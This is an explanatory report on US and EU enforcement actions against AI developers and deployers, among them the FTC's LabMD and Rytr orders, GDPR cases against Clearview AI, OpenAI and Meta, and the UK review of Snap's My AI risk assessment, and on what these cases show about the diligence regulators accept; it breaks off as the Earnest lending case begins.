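# What enforcement actions against AI deployments show about the diligence regulators accept

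## How to read an enforcement action as evidence

An enforcement action is a formal step that a public authority takes against a company, such as an investigation, a lawsuit, an order, a fine, a ban or a decision to close the file. Authorities in the United States and Europe have taken such steps over facial recognition in shops, chatbots, training data scraped from the web, credit models and, in 2026, autonomous AI agents. The companies included both developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them on people.

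Most of these cases rest on general laws that predate current AI. The most important are Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and neither lists accuracy tests or sets a minimum amount of staff training. A company therefore has to infer how much checking is enough from what authorities have faulted, required or accepted in particular cases. This inference is easy to get wrong because many more cases end in a settlement than in a judgment, and because orders can be reversed. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled one of its own AI orders because it found that the company had broken no law.

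### What Section 5 prohibits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has up to five commissioners, who vote on each case. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Unfairness and deception are separate charges with separate tests.

To prove deception, the FTC must show three things: there was a representation, omission or practice; it was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably; and it was material, which roughly means that it could sway their choices. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) drew these elements from appeals court rulings. The agency does not have to find a consumer who was deceived.

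A practice can be unfair without any false statement. It must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. For example, if a lender's model wrongly rejects good applicants, they cannot avoid the harm because they cannot see the error. The dispute would then be about how much the rejections hurt them and how much the model helps everyone else.

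The test is this strict because the FTC once overreached. Judge Tjoflat (2018) recounts in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* that the agency used to ask, among other things, whether a practice was immoral or unscrupulous, and in 1978 tried on that basis to ban all advertising directed at children. Congress refused to fund the agency, which shut down for several days. In 1980 the commissioners set out the injury test in a letter to two senators, and Congress later put it into the statute. The FTC therefore cannot base a case on distaste for a technology.

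In many Section 5 cases, the main consequence is the terms of the order, not money. In the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agency told the Senate that Section 13(b), which it had long used to recover money in fraud cases, does not let it obtain money for consumers over Section 5 violations. For violating an existing order, however, a court could in 2018 impose up to $41,484 per violation, or per day of a continuing one.

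### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR governs the use of personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person, such as a face on a shop camera or a name on a scraped web page. Article 5 requires companies to follow principles such as lawfulness, transparency and accuracy and, under a duty of accountability, to be able to demonstrate that they do. A company with no records to produce is therefore in breach even if nobody was harmed, whereas the FTC must show injury or deception under Section 5. For high-risk uses, the GDPR also requires a written risk assessment in advance, called a data protection impact assessment.

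Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. A company that relies on legitimate interests has to weigh its purpose against the rights of the people whose data it uses, and accountability means it should be able to show that it did so.

Fines come in two tiers. Breaches of the principles, of the rules on legal basis or of people's rights carry fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For more procedural duties, including the impact assessment, the ceiling is €10 million or 2 percent. Authorities can also order a company to stop using data or to erase it, which may do more harm than the fine to a company with an AI product.

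When a company operates across EU borders, the authority of the country where it has its main establishment becomes the lead authority, which investigates and drafts the decision. The other authorities concerned can object, and the European Data Protection Board settles what they cannot agree on. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so any national authority can act against it alone, which is why several separately fined Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company. This matters when reading a case because only a lead authority's decision has been open to objection from its peers. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Information Commissioner's Office decides alone.

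### Faulted, required, credited

Cases give three kinds of signal about diligence. An authority may have faulted a practice, required one, or credited one as adequate.

The FTC alleged in a 2023 complaint that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition without testing its accuracy. Other deployers can learn of a risk from such an allegation, but authorities usually blame a combination of failings. The FTC, for example, charged the medical laboratory LabMD with practices that "taken together" left patient data insecure. Such a charge doesn't show whether any one of the omissions would have been enough on its own.

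An authority requires a practice because it thinks the practice will fix a particular company's problem, so the requirement may exceed what the law demands of other companies. A missing term also doesn't mean that the authority thought the measure unnecessary. When an advocacy group asked the FTC to make the software company Rytr conduct impact assessments and keep records of its training data, the FTC (2024) answered that such terms would go beyond the scope of the matter. That answer concerned one settlement, and a company would be unwise to read it as permission to skip impact assessments.

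Practices that regulators credit are the most useful to a deployer and by far the rarest. In 2024, for example, the UK regulator closed its investigation of Snapchat's My AI chatbot after accepting a revised risk assessment.

The public record contains many examples of inadequate diligence but almost none of diligence that was just sufficient. Authorities announce lawsuits and fines, but they seldom publish anything about a company whose testing satisfied them, and they never open a file on most companies that test well. Readers also cannot count the companies that did the same as a punished one and heard nothing from the regulator.

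Settlements distort the record further. A consent order is a settlement with binding terms that a company accepts, usually without admitting the allegations. The company may sign because litigation would be more expensive than complying, or because the terms require little change. Rytr, for example, had already stopped offering its review-writing tool when the FTC announced a settlement that banned it. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, warned that settlements let the FTC advance claims that a court would be very unlikely to accept, and that other companies, fearing the same treatment, adjust their conduct anyway.

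### Which documents deserve the most weight

A court judgment on the merits is the strongest evidence, because someone independent has heard both sides, but it is evidence only of what the court decided. In *LabMD v. FTC*, a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's order but assumed, without deciding, that the laboratory's conduct had been unfair.

A contested decision comes next. The authority makes findings after the company has defended itself, as in the FTC's 2016 decision against LabMD and most GDPR fines. The weakness is that the authority acts as both accuser and judge, and courts sometimes overturn its decisions, as an Italian court did with a fine over ChatGPT.

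A consent order, such as the one Rytr accepted in 2024, ranks below that. It is good evidence of what an authority wanted and what one company would accept, but poor evidence of what a court would require.

A complaint is weaker still, since it contains one side's untested allegations. The FTC alleged in its complaint that Rytr's review tool had little or no legitimate use, and two of the five commissioners found that implausible. Press releases are the weakest evidence. The FTC's release on the 2025 Rytr reversal gives the vote, the outcome and a quotation from an official, but omits the analysis of when a toolmaker is responsible for its customers' deception, which other toolmakers need.

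### LabMD and the order to be "reasonable"

LabMD tested patient samples for cancer. In 2005 someone installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers and test codes. Tiversa, a data security firm, downloaded the file in 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to get the file.

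The FTC issued a complaint against LabMD in 2013, but an administrative law judge dismissed it because the agency had not proved that lax security caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. In 2016 the commissioners reversed the dismissal. They held that the disclosure was itself a privacy harm and that exposure on the network was likely to cause substantial injury. They ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order required a risk assessment, regular testing, supervision of suppliers and an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

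The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, vacated the order in 2018 because an order that carries heavy penalties must specify what a company has to do or stop doing. Tjoflat illustrated the problem with an imagined enforcement hearing. The FTC complains that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, x. LabMD calls an expert who testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and the FTC calls an equally qualified expert who disagrees. The order gives the judge no way to decide between them, so the judge cannot find a violation. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could return for y and then z, until the court was running the business. Tjoflat suggested that if the FTC had charged only the LimeWire installation, it might have won a narrow, enforceable order requiring LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs.

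The ruling reached beyond three states, because a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. The agency changed how it drafted orders and acknowledged that it had been "mindful" of the decision, in a line reproduced in *New and improved*. Inside Privacy's *FTC summarizes 2019 changes to data security orders* lists the requirements in seven new orders: annual staff training, access controls, monitoring for incidents, patch management and safeguards such as encryption. The FTC (2020) also gave itself the power to approve the outside assessors every two years, and required companies to present their written programme to the board annually and senior officers to certify compliance.

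These later orders are much more useful to a deployer as checklists than the old ones were. But the FTC chose the measures to fit each complaint, and it made them detailed so that it could enforce them. A patching rule in one order shows that patching was a problem at that company, not that the rest of the list would satisfy the FTC elsewhere.

### Rytr, and what a reversal does to older orders

The Rytr order had specific terms, but they did not protect it. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with 43 "use cases", such as emails and blog posts. In April 2021 it began offering one for reviews, in which a subscriber entered keywords or a product title, chose a tone, and received up to three drafts. In September 2024 the FTC voted three to two to issue a complaint. It alleged that the drafts contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed and would almost certainly be false if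 posted. The FTC counted 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews and 114 who had each generated more than 1,000. One subscriber had produced reviews for garage door repair companies all over the country.

The FTC brought two charges against Rytr. The unfairness charge was that Rytr offered a service likely to flood the market with fake reviews. The other was "means and instrumentalities", a doctrine under which a supplier violates Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive the public. The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes a settlement that banned Rytr from offering any service dedicated to or promoted as generating reviews, under an order due to last 20 years. The order became final in December 2024.

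Ferguson objected that the FTC had not identified a single published Rytr review. On his reading of the precedents, a supplier of a product with both honest and dishonest uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. Otherwise the makers of pencils and word processors would be liable too. Holyoak objected that the unfairness charge rested on speculation about injury and left out the benefits. A draft can remind a reviewer of something she would have forgotten to mention, and offering three variants makes little sense if users were meant to post them blindly.

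The two camps disagreed less about the law than they seemed to. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the complaint if the tool really had next to no legitimate use, so the dispute was largely about what people bought it for. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, argued that they bought it to fabricate reviews, since an honest customer has no economic incentive to pay for help with a review and Rytr appeared to market the tool to businesses. Consumer Reports (2024) called the resulting injury to consumers foreseeable. The usage figures support Rytr's critics on this point, as it is hard to imagine an honest customer with 10,000 reviews to write. But the FTC had no evidence that any of those drafts reached a reader.

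Politics then changed the outcome. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in January 2025, and the AI Action Plan that followed in July directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the two sitting commissioners, Ferguson (by then chairman) and Mark Meador, voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* follows the dissents closely. The commissioners found that Rytr had not supplied deceptive marketing material and that its product was not inherently deceptive. They also found that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known of unlawful use, and did not adequately allege injury or show that harm outweighed benefits. They concluded that, without a violation, the order burdened innovation and protected nobody.

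Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) called the decision a "green light for scammers" and accused the FTC of putting technology companies' profits over people. The brief statement does not answer the point about knowledge. A better objection is that the commissioners judged the case by the gaps in a complaint that the FTC never had to prove, and a complaint written for settlement need not contain everything the staff could have shown at trial. However, both dissenters said in 2024 that they knew of no evidence that anyone had posted a Rytr review, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

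Some older orders lose more weight as evidence than others. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* counts only a handful of times in 25 years that the FTC reopened a decision unprompted, nearly always to modify it. Rytr's order was unusually vulnerable because it rested on what customers might do and because one dissenter, Ferguson, later became chairman. Orders about a company's own false claims look much less likely to be set aside. On the day he dissented in Rytr, Ferguson supported the settlement with DoNotPay, which the FTC had charged with deceiving consumers about its AI service, and the 2025 order setting Rytr aside cites that case with approval. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, finds the same division in the agency's later cases. Rite Aid falls in between because the FTC relied on unfairness,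 as in Rytr, but over the company's use of a tool on its own shoppers.

The reversal may not be permanent either. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* points out that a future Commission could bring cases over conduct from earlier years, even if the present one paid that conduct little attention. The law firm advises makers of tools with both honest and dishonest uses to document their design choices and compliance decisions as they make them.

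## Showing a legal right to the training data

A developer that trains a model on personal data can rarely ask millions of people for consent, so it usually relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, explained how to check that choice in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must have a legitimate purpose and need the personal data for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interests.

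The EDPB left the outcome of each case to the authority that handles it, so a developer has to look at individual cases to see which justifications regulators accept. Authorities found that Clearview AI and OpenAI had no legal basis. Meta's training on public Facebook and Instagram posts is the best counterexample, because an authority reviewed the plan, a court worked through the whole test, and neither stopped it.

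### Clearview AI and photographs that anyone can see

Clearview AI copies images of faces from the public web into a global database that its customers, police and security agencies, use to identify people. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. All four authorities found that it had no legal basis for the database, and they also faulted how it informed people or answered their requests. The French authority reasoned that people whose photographs are online do not expect a company to use those photographs to build a facial recognition system for police. Clearview therefore failed the balancing step even though the photographs were public.

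France demanded a further €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the order to stop. The company maintains that European law does not apply to it, and it is not known to have paid any of these fines.

In the United Kingdom, the dispute over Clearview has been about jurisdiction from the start. The Information Commissioner's Office fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to change its practices, but a tribunal overturned both measures in October 2023. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025), the tribunal held that Clearview's work fell outside the GDPR because it served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies and their contractors.

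The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges held that Clearview's work relates to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that selling to foreign governments does not exempt it. They returned the case to the lower tribunal, which still has to decide whether the fine was justified. In December 2025 Clearview got permission to appeal the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal, so three and a half years after the fine, no UK judge had ruled on the scraping itself.

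Four authorities reaching the same finding is good evidence of what regulators reject. But Clearview is an extreme case, since its product exists to identify strangers by their faces. The EDPB expects some web scraping to be acceptable if the developer adds enough safeguards, so the Clearview fines do not establish whether regulators would accept scraping to train a language model.

### ChatGPT in Italy

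On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned the service. The Garante allowed ChatGPT to return within weeks, after OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced age checks.

This did not clear OpenAI's earlier conduct. The Garante kept investigating and fined the company €15 million in November 2024. Its main finding on training, quoted in Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024), was that OpenAI had used personal data without first identifying an appropriate legal basis. On this view, OpenAI failed because it had not chosen a basis when it started, regardless of how its interests compared with the public's. A developer cannot fix this by writing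 a justification after launch. In 2025 the Garante faulted the maker of the companion chatbot Replika for the same omission.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) lists the other grounds: shortcomings in the privacy policy, no age verification, and failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach or run an information campaign it had ordered. In addition to the fine, OpenAI had to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

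The Court of Rome (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI on 18 March, on just one of the company's ten grounds of appeal. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024, but the court ruled that it should have sent the file to Ireland because it had not issued a final decision when OpenAI gained its EU establishment. Other national authorities had already sent their files there.

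The court did not decide whether OpenAI had a right to the data. The annulment therefore does not show that training without a stated legal basis is acceptable, and the fine now shows only what one authority objected to. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) includes the view that the findings were difficult to contest. It also reports that in March 2026 the Garante was still waiting for the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal. The reasons came out in May, and no appeal appears to have become public since.

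ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) to take up the allegations, but the DPC has not announced a decision on them. Its public statements on AI mostly describe talks with companies. The latest, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports discussions with several global technology companies about agents and related model training.

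The ruling also means that once a national authority recognises the EU establishment of a developer based outside the EU, that authority takes over as lead authority, even in cases that other authorities have already opened.

### Meta's purpose, and why it needed real posts

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish authority that it planned to train its Llama language models on public posts by adults in the EU. The authority raised concerns, the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and in June Meta paused the plan. After the EDPB published its Opinion, Meta presented a revised plan and announced that training would start on 27 May 2025. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May.

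The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the ruling offers important guidance to every company that wants to train on customer data. That is fair, but the judges had little time and applied a lower standard of proof, under which Meta had to show only that its account was more likely true than not. They also could not refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

Meta had little trouble showing that its purpose qualified. The EDPB's Opinion requires an interest to be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative, and gives a conversational assistant as an example that may qualify. Meta described an assistant that would answer questions in chats, help plan holidays, draft texts and create images, adapted to regional customs, and Meta was ready to start at once.

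In *AI hot mess*, Pesch (2025), a law professor, objects that the judges assessed the wrong product. Pesch points out that Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model that other developers can build on, and that the judgment never mentions it. Someone might use such a model to sort job applications, which would pose quite different risks to the people in the data. The objection seems right. The EDPB expects a developer to say what type of model it is building and whether it will distribute it to others, and a stated purpose that covers only the most benign use omits this information.

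Necessity was harder to show. The EDPB treats personal data as unnecessary if the developer could reach the same goal with a model that uses none. The consumer organisation suggested using anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with Meta's AI, and argued that Meta had to justify every data point. The court agreed that Meta bore the burden of proof, but it saw no alternative reliable enough. It also refused to set conditions that no developer could meet, since the EDPB had accepted that legitimate interests can support AI training. The judges thought scraping the web instead would have been more intrusive, because Meta's safeguards would not have worked there.

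Much of this reasoning depended on the regional purpose. Meta said it needed European posts to learn European customs, and the court thought it at least probable that no other data would serve that purpose. A developer that wanted the posts only to have more text would find it harder to show necessity. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, whom the court heard as Meta's local supervisor, had doubts only about especially intrusive items such as number plates and credit card numbers. The court considered that Meta's removal of identifying details addressed these doubts.

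### What people could expect

Meta won the balancing step even though it lost an important point. The court thought that training would seldom cause new social or professional harm, because the posts were already public and appeared in search engines. It weighed this against the risk that a model memorises personal details and repeats them, and the difficulty of deleting anything from a trained model.

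The court then asked whether users could have expected this use of their posts. It found that they could for anything posted from 26 June 2024, the date Meta had publicly given for the start of training before postponing it, but not for older posts. Meta pointed out that AI companies commonly scrape the web, but the judges answered that industry practices, which may themselves be abusive, do not determine what people may reasonably expect. They also found that a general expectation that a service will improve its products does not cover building a new AI model. The EDPB likewise warns that mentioning a use in a privacy policy is not enough to make users expect it.

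Most of the material was presumably older than June 2024, so Meta needed something else to win the balancing test. The court relied mainly on the right to object. It also counted the EU's stated ambition to lead in trustworthy AI in Meta's favour, which is a generous way to weigh one company's commercial interest.

### Safeguards and the right to object

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), issued two days before the Cologne ruling, lists the changes Meta had made. Meta had notified all users in 2024 and again in 2025, made its objection form easier to use and available inside the apps, and given people longer to respond. It had explained how to switch old posts from public to private. It had also removed identifying details from the data, filtered the data sets and the model's output, and updated its legitimate-interests assessment and data protection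 impact assessment.

The Cologne court accepted these measures too. It found that six weeks gave users enough time to decide and that Meta's email and in-app notices were clear enough for an average user. It treated a missing or faulty impact assessment as a separate offence, which can bring a fine but does not make the training unlawful.

Not every safeguard counts in the balancing. The EDPB excludes anything that the GDPR already requires. A company that relies on legitimate interests must in any case let people object on grounds relating to their particular situation, so it gains credit only by going further, for instance with an opt-out that needs no reasons and comes before training begins. The EDPB's other examples include:

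- waiting for a reasonable time between collecting the data and using it;
- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones;
- letting people report that a model has reproduced their data;
- for scraped data, leaving out sensitive sites, respecting files that tell crawlers to stay away, and keeping a list of people who do not want their data collected;
- publishing the balancing test.

How a company tells people about the training also matters. X, by contrast with Meta, began training its Grok model on users' posts by default, and Pesch reports that most users found out from a viral post. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to the High Court to stop the training, and X agreed to stop permanently.

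The weak point of Meta's objection form is that it does not cover other people's posts. Someone who appears in a photograph posted by a friend, school or sports club cannot use the form to object, whether or not they have an account. Even users who have objected may end up in the training data this way, as Meta's help pages acknowledge. The court saw this but considered the intrusion slight enough to accept. A developer could close part of the gap by letting people search for and report posts about themselves.

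Timing is also a problem. Christine Steffen of the consumer organisation warned that data is difficult to retrieve once a model has learned from it (The Decoder, *Meta can use public Facebook and Instagram data for AI training*). Meta promised in court not to reuse such data in later training runs, so that the information would gradually fade. An objection is therefore much more useful before training than after it, which explains why the Belgian, Dutch and Hamburg authorities urged anyone unwilling to take part to object in time (Euronews, 2025).

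The Irish authority did not declare the training lawful in its statement, which, as Pesch notes, mentions no GDPR provision. It chose not to forbid Meta's plan and required the company to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. The Cologne judges still gave the authority's position considerable weight. Hamburg's commissioner told them that he would start urgent proceedings against Meta, but he dropped the idea after the ruling to keep the European position consistent. So several authorities that appear to have agreed may instead have been following one another.

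A developer planning something similar will probably find the Data Protection Commission's later publication, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), more useful than the statement. It draws on the Commission's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 and has chapters on legal basis, the right to object and common pitfalls in documentation.

### Sensitive data, the weakest part of Meta's case

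Legitimate interests cannot justify the use of data about health, political opinions, religion and similar matters. Article 9 of the GDPR bans using such data unless a specific exception applies, and the court was certain that Meta's training data contained some. It held that users' public posts about themselves fell under the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public. Nobody can waive this protection for someone else, so the exception did not cover a user's post about a friend's illness.

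The Cologne court avoided applying Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data by comparing Meta to a search engine. The Court of Justice has held that a search engine must deal with sensitive data in its results once the person concerned asks it to. The Cologne judges reasoned that a developer who does not set out to collect such data should also have to act only on request. They admitted that the Court of Justice had elsewhere refused to make the ban depend on a company's intent, and that a full trial might require referring a question to that court. Moos (2025), a German data protection lawyer, says the argument is on "thin ice", although he supports the attempt to limit Article 9.

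Later rulings have not made this legal position more secure. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's application to stop the training, but only because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. According to Moos, that court disagreed with the Cologne court on sensitive data. In December 2025 Austria's Supreme Court ruled against Meta in a case about personalised advertising. Marchandon reported for Reuters that the court rejected Meta's arguments that it does not collect sensitive data intentionally and cannot technically separate it from other data. Advertising profiles differ from training data because they exist to draw conclusions about individuals. Even so, a developer would be unwise to rely on the argument that it collected sensitive data by accident. It is safer to filter the data before training and record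 what the filter removed.

The Austrian court also ordered Meta to give the plaintiff, Max Schrems, a complete copy of his data within 14 days. JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta’s personalized ads unlawful* (2025) reports that the copy had to include the exact sources, purposes and recipients. A developer that cannot trace where its training data came from could not comply with such an order.

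### Claiming that a model is anonymous

Some developers try to avoid these questions by arguing that the finished model contains no personal data. If they are right, the GDPR still applies to training the model but not to running it. Hamburg's commissioner took this view of language models in a 2024 discussion paper, but Pesch reports that he abandoned it at the Cologne hearing. The Schleswig court reasoned, in Moos's summary, that if personal data comes out of a model, the model must contain it.

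The EDPB rejects a general answer to whether AI models are anonymous and sets a demanding test. Both the chance of extracting a person's training data directly from the model and the chance of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, must be insignificant, given the means someone is reasonably likely to use. This has to hold for every person in the data. A model that anyone can download needs to withstand more than one that only a company's own staff can reach.

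An authority that receives such a claim should ideally find the following in the developer's files:

- any data protection impact assessment, or the decision that none was necessary, and the advice of the company's data protection officer;
- the measures that the developer took to make people harder to identify, for each source of training data, with web addresses and the threat model behind them;
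- the measures at later stages of the model's life that removed personal data or checked for it;
- evidence that the model resists attack, including the ratio of training data to parameters, measures of how likely re-identification is, and test reports that record who tested the model, when, how and with what results;
- what the developer told deployers and the public about the remaining risks.

The tests should cover known attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set, and regurgitation, in which the model repeats its training data. Passing them shows resistance only to those attacks, so a developer has to test again as methods improve. If the developer's documentation does not convince the authority, the authority can find a breach of accountability without showing that anyone extracted data. A developer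 that claims the GDPR does not apply, but lacks this evidence, may therefore be worse off than one that accepts that it applies and does the balancing properly.

### When the training was unlawful

If the developer had no right to the data, the authority can fine the developer, restrict the use of the data, or order the developer to erase the data set or even the model. The EDPB distinguishes three situations for anyone who wants to keep using such a model.

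If the developer itself runs a model that still contains personal data, the original breach counts against it when it tries to justify the new use. The breach does not automatically make that use unlawful, so the authority has to look at the circumstances.

A company that deploys another company's model has to make its own check. It should ask where the data came from, whether any of it originated in a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found the training unlawful. The greater the risk to the people in the data, the more thorough the check must be. A retailer that adds a chatbot to its website could reasonably do less than a bank that uses the same model to assess customers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law. A deployer should keep that declaration, but the EDPB does not treat it as conclusive.

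If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later operation, although the developer remains liable for the training. A developer with a doubtful data set therefore has a strong reason to claim anonymity, so a deployer has good reason to ask for the test reports before accepting the claim.

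## Writing a risk assessment before launch

A company with a right to use the data can still build a product that harms people. For high-risk uses, the data protection impact assessment is meant to identify such harms before launch. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) lists signs of high risk, including new technology, scoring of people, sensitive data and data about people who cannot easily refuse. A chatbot open to the public will usually show several of these signs.

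### What the assessment must contain

Article 35 of the GDPR lists four parts:

- a systematic description of what the company will do with the data, and why;
- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate to the purpose;
- an assessment of the risks to people;
- the measures that will address those risks.

In *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), which closed its case on Snapchat's chatbot, the UK's ICO explained how it interprets the parts of a risk assessment. The description should cover how the company collects, uses, shares and keeps the data, and on what scale. The assessment of necessity includes whether other reasonable means would achieve the same result. The risks include any harm to people, not just loss of privacy, and the company has to judge how likely and how severe each one is. It must then consider ways to reduce each risk and record their effect.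 If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the company to consult the authority before it starts.

The EDPB published its common template in April 2026 and invited comments until June. Once it is final, national authorities are due to adopt it or make their own forms compatible with it. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) adds several instructions that make an empty assessment easier to spot. A company labels each control as planned, partially implemented or implemented, and may label a control implemented only if it works in the live product and there is evidence of that. It lists the risks of faults and attacks separately from the risks that exist even when everything works as designed. It may have to treat a very severe harm as unacceptable however unlikely the harm is. A responsible official then approves the document and records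 one of four decisions: abandon the plan, consult the authority, go ahead, or go ahead once stated conditions are met.

### What Snap's early assessments lacked

Snap launched My AI for its paying UK subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT models, and Microsoft supplies the advertisements in its replies. Snap dated its first risk assessment three days before the February launch and had revised it three times by 26 May.

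In October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out provisional findings and lets the company respond. The ICO warned that Snap might have to withdraw My AI from UK users until it had assessed the risks adequately (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023).

The ICO provisionally found gaps in all four parts of the assessment. Snap had not explained how it used conversations for advertising, or how long it kept each kind of data. It had not considered whether people would tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search box. It had left out the risks of advertising to teenagers and of handling sensitive data on a large scale. In its risk table, it used one-word ratings, such as "probable" or "significant", without reasons.

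Snap's measures to reduce the risks were also limited. Snap wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, who made up about 35 percent of My AI's daily users before the general release, but the first two versions of the assessment contained no extra measures for them. Snap also claimed that its internal policies virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking conversations, but did not describe those policies.

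The first three versions of Snap's risk assessment relied on an in-app notice telling users not to share confidential or sensitive information. While the assessment still relied on this notice, Snap moved it to a support page without recording why, despite evidence that users were sharing sensitive information.

All four versions of Snap's risk assessment rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it "accepted", which should have led Snap to consult the ICO before launch. Snap said this was a clerical error. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that meetings in February 2023 had settled on "medium", and that staff had copied the mistake into each later version without noticing it. The ICO remarked that Snap had called its process "careful, thorough and rigorous", but it accepted the explanation.

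### The version that passed

Snap sent the ICO a fifth version of its risk assessment on 22 November 2023. It traced each type of message through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, and listed the data each company received. It set out retention periods, such as 180 days for the technical data attached to a query. It also included user numbers, for which the fourth version had referred readers to Snap's data science team.

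The risk table became a reasoned analysis of seven risks:

- biased, harmful or misleading answers;
- users sharing sensitive data;
- unauthorised access to conversations;
- teenagers sharing too much or relying on the chatbot for emotional support;
- users who cannot remove My AI from their chat feed wrongly assuming that it uses their data anyway;
- location data that helps to identify someone;
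- data about people who appear in other users' conversations.

For each risk, Snap explained its likelihood and severity ratings, described its controls and rated the remaining risk. It also listed the alternative measures it had considered and why it rejected them. The ICO treated this as evidence of how extensive the analysis was. A separate part of the assessment went through the 15 principles of the ICO's children's code and described measures for teenagers, such as using the lower of a user's stated and estimated age.

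The ICO accepted Snap's risk assessment even though Snap rated the risk from sensitive data as medium both before and after its controls.

The ICO credited the quality of Snap's reasoning but did not endorse its conclusions or clear My AI. For example, it took no position on Snap's argument that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" with a chatbot than with a search engine. It also did not decide whether Snap had a valid legal basis or kept data for too long. It cited a 2019 High Court ruling on South Wales Police, under which an assessment needs "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration" and fails if its starting point is "demonstrably false" or the work is "clearly lacking".

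### Why Snap paid nothing

The ICO had proposed to stop My AI until Snap produced an adequate assessment. Once Snap produced one, the ICO had nothing left to order and closed the case in May 2024. It never made a final finding on the first four versions of the assessment, although Snap had relied on them for almost nine months.

Stephen Almond, the ICO's director of regulatory risk, called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (ICO, 2024). He said companies must assess and mitigate the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market, and that the ICO would use all its powers, including fines.

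The outcome somewhat weakens this warning, because a company could conclude that it may launch first and write the assessment once the regulator intervenes. That would be unwise, because Snap came close to losing the product in the UK. My AI was also the first generative AI feature in a major UK messaging service, so later companies will find it harder to plead inexperience.

### Earnest and the tests nobody ran

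Earnest is a US student lender that uses AI models to help decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office made its case against Earnest public in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (July 2025). The settlement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, is a form of consent order. Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting them.

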